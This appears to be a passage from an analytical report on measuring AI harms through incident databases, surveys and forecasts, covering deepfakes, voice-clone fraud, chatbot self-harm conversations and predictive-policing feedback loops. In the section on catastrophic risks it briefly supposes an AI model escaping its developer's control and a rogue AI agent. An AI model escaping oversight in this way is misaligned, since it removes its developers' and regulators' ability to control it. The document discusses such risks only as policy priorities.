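Platforms can count some harms far more often than a survey can. Every three months they could publish how many requests they received to remove sexual deepfakes, how many deepfakes their own moderators found before anyone reported them, and how many accounts were affected, by country and language. Chatbot companies could publish how many conversations show signs of suicidal intent and how often the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI has released such figures, but voluntarily and only for some periods.

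Separate counts of requests and of fakes found by moderators are especially useful. If moderators find ten fakes for every one that a victim reports, few victims are coming forward, though one cannot tell from the figures alone whether the rest are ashamed or unaware of the fakes.

Companies can also make their numbers look better by narrowing a definition or searching less. Outside auditors would therefore need to check the method and re-examine a sample of cases. A survey would still be needed to check for cases the platforms cannot see.

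### Rules for using counts in policy

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, civil society, industry and universities, and found that they consistently needed to know which harms are growing. Officials will keep using incident counts for this because they often have nothing else, but a few rules would make mistakes less likely.

- Define the question before looking at the count. Mengesha and colleagues suggest the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", which fixes the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm and the period. "How many US adults who received a call in a cloned voice lost money in 2026?" is a question that data could answer. "How bad is deepfake fraud?" is not.
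- Never treat an absence of records as an absence of harm. If 1,000 people suffer a harm and each case has a 0.1% chance of entering a database, there is a 37% chance that it will contain none of them.
- Publish an estimate of coverage beside every count, as a range if necessary. If nobody has measured coverage, write "coverage unknown" in the same table, not in a footnote.
- Do not rank harms by their counts unless the ranking would survive any plausible difference in coverage.
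- Never reward an agency or a company for a falling number of reports, because the easiest way to achieve one is to discourage victims.

In the American military, reports of sexual assault rose between 2012 and 2014 while the estimated number of victims fell. In 2012 the Department of Defense estimated that about 26,000 service members had suffered unwanted sexual contact in the past year, and about 11% of that number, roughly 2,900, reported an assault. In 2014 the estimate was about 20,000, and about 23% of that number, roughly 4,700, reported one. An official who saw only the reports would have concluded that the problem had grown by more than half.

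When nobody knows how common a harm is, a government can still act at once if a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is severe. It should pay for a survey first if the safeguard is expensive and its value depends on how many people are affected.

### Privacy, false reports and cost

A leak of survey answers about sexual images or lost savings could hurt respondents badly. The questions themselves could also upset people, though this fear seems somewhat exaggerated. A 2015 meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues combined 70 samples of people who had taken part in research on trauma. Participants generally reported low to moderate distress and did not regret taking part, although those with a history of trauma were more upset than others. Because these people had all agreed to take part, a survey should still let respondents skip any question and give them a helpline number.

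An entry about a 15-year-old girl at a village school can identify her even without a name, so databases should publish such cases only as part of larger totals. Governments should also hesitate before requiring helplines to pass cases to the police, because a duty meant to produce more records can make people less willing to disclose what happened. In a 2020 study by Carrie Lippy and colleagues of people who had contacted an American domestic violence hotline, more than a third said they had avoided asking someone for help because that person might have to report the abuse.

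Open channels will also attract false and mistaken reports, and AI makes it easy to write them in bulk. Database operators can limit the damage by recording separately whether the harm happened and whether AI was involved, with the evidence for each. They might then report 400 cases of alleged voice-clone fraud and state that a bank or the police had confirmed the use of AI in 90 of them. Rejecting all unconfirmed reports would exclude most of the victims whose scammers left no recording, even though it would make the data look cleaner. Public entries should not name accused people until an investigation supports the claim.

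Surveys and reporting duties cost money, though perhaps less than expected. At an invented price of $50 per online interview, 30,000 interviews would cost $1.5 million. Interviews at home would cost several times as much, while adding questions to an existing survey would cost less. The burden on companies would stay reasonable if they filed a full report on each grave case and only a quarterly total for milder ones. This would also address the Commission's concern about flooding authorities with reports, while still counting the milder harms.

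### Should governments concentrate on catastrophic risks?

Some people would rather spend the effort on preventing disasters that have not happened yet, which a survey of victims would not help with. A society can improve its defences against scams by learning from thousands of them, but it may not recover from an AI-assisted pandemic. Police and consumer agencies already deal with fraud and sexual abuse, whereas almost nobody outside the AI companies can observe a model that escapes its developer's control. These are good reasons for the state laws' narrow thresholds and for GovAI's proposal to make companies report near misses too.

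The two aims compete for money and political attention, but much less for staff, since the statistics office that surveys people about fake nudes would not be the body investigating a rogue AI agent. A regulator of advanced AI can reasonably spend most of its time on catastrophic risks. But if its reports later become the government's only official count of AI incidents, that count could include 20 visa applications that harmed nobody and leave out everyone who lost their savings to a cloned voice.

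## Trends and forecasts built on incident counts

Database entries are convenient to forecast because they are easy to check. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, asked how many incidents and hazards involving healthcare, drugs and biotechnology "will occur" from February to May 2026. The answer is the total on AIM's chart for those months. The chart showed 59 for the same months of 2024 and 103 for 2025. On the day the question opened, forecasters gave a 72.5% chance of a total between 105 and 134.

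To forecast AIM's total well, a forecaster has to predict news coverage and the behaviour of AIM's software as well as harm to patients. AIM also counts hazards, so an article about a possible future danger adds as much to the total as an injury does. The total rose 75% between 2024 and 2025, and AIM's switch to language models during that period may explain part of the rise. A patient who never learned that an algorithm had ranked her low for treatment would probably not appear in the count.

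The question is still useful to anyone who needs to know how many entries to expect, but the wording "will occur" invites people to read the answer as a forecast of harm. Descriptions of past trends can be misread in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking share of AIID between 2021 and 2025. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the share would also shrink if the number of such failures stayed constant while reports of deepfakes multiplied.

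### Adjusting deepfake counts for delay, exposure and media attention

Abraham and colleagues made three adjustments to AIID's deepfake counts to try to remove some of these distortions. Their data covered 296 incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025.

The first corrects for delay. Some recent incidents have not reached the database yet, so the team divided each recent count by the share of incidents that normally arrive in that time. If AIID has four incidents for last month and normally receives 40% within a month, the estimate is ten. Since 2021 the median delay has been one day, and 97.7% of incidents have arrived within four months. The team therefore adjusted only the last four months, by a factor of five at most. This corrects for late records but not for incidents that never reach the database because the victim tells nobody.

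For exposure, they used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can give a program a star, which works like a bookmark. The team added up the stars and halved the weight of each one every 24 months, since old software falls out of use. To measure media attention, they took worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". Their model of the expected number of incidents $\mu_t$ in month $t$ is

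$$\log \mu_t = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \beta_3 M_t + \log S_t,$$

where $M_t$ is search interest and $S_t$ the index of stars. The stars have no coefficient of their own, so the model assumes that twice the stars means twice the incidents, other things being equal.

When search interest was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 1.88 times as high, but with a p-value of 0.121, this could easily be chance. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, so media attention might have no effect or might quadruple the count. Real incidents can also cause searches, as when the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024 made people look up the term. Adjusting for search interest may therefore remove some real harm from the trend along with the effect of publicity.

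The team then compared the actual counts with the expected ones and looked for lasting shifts in the difference. They found one in March 2022. AIID had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before then and an average of 6.5 afterwards. They concluded that the risk had permanently increased.

Recorded incidents certainly rose, but it is unclear when the rise began. When the team reran the analysis with stars that lost half their weight in six or 12 months, the break moved to February 2022. A rerun with the original 24 months put it in September 2021. Dividing the same data more finely puts the big jump in January 2023, when the unadjusted counts also surged. Abraham and colleagues attribute the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to date from 2023, which would be too late to have caused it.

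The difference is also harder to interpret than its name, "media-adjusted excess risk", suggests. The expected count already includes a curve over time, so a positive value means that a month's count was above the fitted curve. It does not mean that deepfakes did more harm each time someone used the software.

The test of policies is even weaker. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before each of 22 events with the three months after, and found that the signal fell significantly after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020. They take this as evidence that early action by platforms worked, but at 0.3 incidents a month, the six-month window would contain about two incidents.

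### Are GitHub stars a good measure of exposure?

GitHub stars show roughly when deepfake software became popular with programmers, but they are a poor measure of how many people use it to harm someone. People can make fake nudes with a phone app or a chatbot without visiting GitHub, and someone who downloads a program there may make one fake or thousands. The four programs that Abraham and colleagues name all swap faces, so their stars are weak evidence about voice cloning.

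The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose incidents and stars both double. The rate per star stays the same, but the rate per use halves if use quadruples and doubles if use does not grow. A similar problem affects the latest data. From February to September 2025, AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, yet the adjusted signal was close to its long-run average because the stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the denominator just grew faster than the count.

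None of the three adjustments accounts for victims' willingness to speak or their ability to recognise AI. If more victims came forward for reasons unrelated to Google searches, the model would show a higher risk.

To forecast incidents, the team went back to the incident counts and corrected them only for delay. Three standard methods gave very different forecasts for the 12 months after September 2025.

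| Method | Forecast, incidents a month | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0–6 | The peak has passed |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5–12 | Incidents settle at a high level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12–21 | Recent growth continues |

Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 provides a rough check on the forecasts. It lists about 29 entries on fraud and at least 13 on sexual deepfakes, or about 14 a month combined. That fits the highest forecast best, although some of the frauds may not have involved deepfakes and some entries may concern older incidents. All three forecast intervals are too narrow because each allows only for error within its own method. McGregor, who worked on the model, told the workshop in May 2026 that estimating current incidents this way is possible, "But also super hard".

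### Classifying trends in harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and ask only whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure each rose or fell.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If either direction is too uncertain, the trend is "Unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of change, not its size. For instance, reported crashes of self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, so the trend is "Mitigating" even though crashes nearly doubled.

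The team's estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm rose by a factor of 1.7, and its estimate of all chatbot conversations about self-harm rose by a factor of three. The team gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two on 4 million harmful conversations means a 95% chance that the true number lies between 2 million and 8 million. The team used its judgment to choose a factor of two for both estimates of harmful conversations and 1.5 for both estimates of all conversations.

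A computer then drew a random value for each of the four quantities from its range, worked out the two trends and recorded the category. It repeated this many times. Changes smaller than about 5% counted as flat and therefore Unclassifiable. The published result was 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

These percentages differ from the shares of simulations that ended in each category, which work out from the team's formulas to about 82% Mitigating, 14% Escalating and 4% flat. Mengesha and colleagues reduce the classifiable total to the difference between the share of simulations in which harm per conversation fell and the share in which it rose, here about 68%, and move the rest to Unclassifiable. This rule is deliberately cautious, but it means that 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

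The result also depends on the chosen factors. With a factor of three for harm, the same formulas give about 39% Mitigating, 49% Unclassifiable and 12% Escalating.

A more serious weakness is that the Mitigating label mostly restates OpenAI's finding that its newer models gave fewer bad answers in its own tests. The team calculated harmful conversations by multiplying all conversations on the subject by OpenAI's failure rates, so harm per conversation is just the average failure rate, which fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. Other chatbots may well have improved too, but the simulation adds no evidence that they did. The incident databases add almost no evidence either, because they supply only a minimum, which is far below the estimates.

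Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match. The scams were hard to classify partly because the FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI, so there was no earlier count of complaints mentioning AI to compare it with. The next count may well be higher simply because victims and officials have become used to asking whether AI was involved.

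### When reporting changes faster than harm

Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because stable biases cancel out. Since records $R$ are true harms $H$ times the inclusion probability $\pi$, the change between two periods is

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{H_2}{H_1} \times \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}.$$

The bias cancels only if the last ratio is 1. Database maintainers can keep their rules fixed, but they cannot control what victims feel able to say or what journalists find interesting.

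Suppose that 10,000 people suffer a harm in the first year and 1% of cases enter the database, which makes 100 records. In the second year, the number of people harmed falls by 20% to 8,000, but a campaign against victim-blaming and better knowledge of AI double the share of cases recorded to 2%. The database gains 160 records that year, 60% more than in the first, even though fewer people were harmed.

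Two other histories would produce the same count.

| Change in true harm | Change in inclusion probability | Records, year 1 | Records, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | Doubles | 100 | 160 |
| Rises by 60% | None | 100 | 160 |
| Rises by 220% | Halves | 100 | 160 |

The last row could describe a harm that journalists no longer treat as news. A forecaster who expected another 60% rise would predict 256 records for the third year in all three cases, but the harm itself has grown by 60% only in the second case.

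The inclusion probability could plausibly double, because the shares of cases that pass each filter are multiplied together. If the share of victims who recognise AI's involvement rises from 30% to 40%, and the share of those who tell someone rises from 20% to 30%, the inclusion probability doubles. Between 2012 and 2014, reports of sexual assault in the American military rose while the estimated number of victims fell, which is close to the example in the first row.

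The assumption of stable bias is more reasonable for some harms. British awareness of AI in loan and benefit decisions hardly changed between the surveys of 2022/23 and 2024, so low awareness probably hid a similar share of those harms in both periods. Companies must report self-driving car crashes whatever the public thinks of the cars. The assumption is doubtful for sexual deepfakes and cloned voices, because laws, school lessons and news coverage about them are all changing.

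### The warning from predictive policing

Forecasts based on records can also distort later records. Predictive policing software uses past crime data to predict where crime will happen, and police then patrol those places. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a widely used program. They gave it Oakland's police records of drug crime for 2010 and had it make a prediction for each day of 2011. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they compared the police data with an estimate of actual drug use built from a national health survey and the city's population data.

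Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that two poor, mostly non-white areas had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other neighbourhoods, although the survey suggested that drug use was even across the city. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then simulated patrols finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra records came in, the algorithm predicted crime in the same places with increasing confidence.

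PredPol's founders responded with a study of Los Angeles. The Markup (2021) reports that it found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the areas. This is a fair answer to the charge that software is worse than people, but it does not show that either was right about where crime happened, since both could have followed the same skewed records.

Drug crime is also a special case because it seldom has a victim who calls the police, so the records largely show where officers looked. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova instead studied crimes that victims report. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. The simulation let them compare predictions with the true hot spots. A standard prediction model trained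 only on the reported crimes shifted some predicted hot spots from high-crime districts with little reporting to districts where victims reported more. Police relying on the model could therefore send too few officers to one district and too many to another, even without biased patrols in the data.

This study is the closer parallel to AI incident databases, where victims are also less likely to report some harms than others. Simulations often omit such differences in reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies one reporting probability to every Baltimore neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations.

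A similar loop could develop with AI incidents. Suppose two harms each have 10,000 victims a year, and the inclusion probability is 1% for the first and 0.5% for the second. The database starts with 100 records a year of the first and 50 of the second. Officials assign extra investigators to the first harm because it has more records, and the investigators raise its inclusion probability by a fifth each year. After three years, the first harm has 173 records a year and the second still has 50, though the two remain equally common. No budget seems to depend on AI incident counts in this way yet, but Atherton's search of the Kosovo press has already shown how quickly extra attention adds entries.

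One safeguard is to look for places whose records differ from those of otherwise similar places. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes this for crime data but cautions that such a difference does not measure how much crime is missing from the records. Researchers could use unusual differences to decide where to run a survey.

### Forecasting harm and reporting separately

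A forecaster can write one question about harm and another about records. For harm, the forecaster might ask what share of Australians aged 16 to 18 will say, in the next survey like the one by Cubitt and colleagues, that someone had shared a sexual image of them in a case involving AI. In 2026 the figure was about 1.7%. For records, the forecaster would ask how many entries on such cases AIID will add for Australia. If the entries double and the survey figure stays flat, reporting has probably changed more than harm.

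Forecasting questions about survey results also need careful resolution rules. The 2026 figure represents only about 30 teenagers, so a survey of the same size could detect only a large change. The rules should specify the survey's wording and how the question resolves if that wording changes. Without such rules, a question on whether rape and sexual assault rose or fell in the US in 2025 could have resolved either way, depending on which questionnaire supplied the 2024 figure. If no survey will take place, question writers should at least ask how many entries "will appear on AIM's chart" on a stated date, since the OECD may relabel or merge entries later.

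Reporting is worth forecasting separately from harm. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 forecasters gave a 58.5% chance that the government will have such a list for AI safety on 1 January 2030. If a list doubled the number of harms recorded, the expected count would be 58.5% higher than if no list were possible, even with no expected change in harm.

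When records are the only evidence, the forecast of harm needs a wider interval than the forecast of records, and much wider for harms that victims tend to keep quiet about. Uncertainty factors of the kind that Mengesha and colleagues use make this easy to calculate. If $u_R$ is the factor for the growth in records and $u_\pi$ the factor for the change in the inclusion probability, and the two errors are independent, the factor for the growth in harm is

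$$u_H = \exp\sqrt{(\ln u_R)^2 + (\ln u_\pi)^2}.$$

Suppose a forecaster expects records of both crashes and sexual deepfakes to double, with $u_R$ = 1.5, and has no reason to expect reporting rates to rise or fall. Crash reporting is fairly stable, so $u_\pi$ might be 1.1, which makes $u_H$ about 1.5. Actual crashes would then grow by a factor of 1.3 to 3. For deepfakes, $u_\pi$ might be 2.5, which makes $u_H$ about 2.7 and gives a range of 0.7 to 5.4. The forecaster could clearly predict that crashes will rise, but not whether sexual deepfakes will become more or less common.
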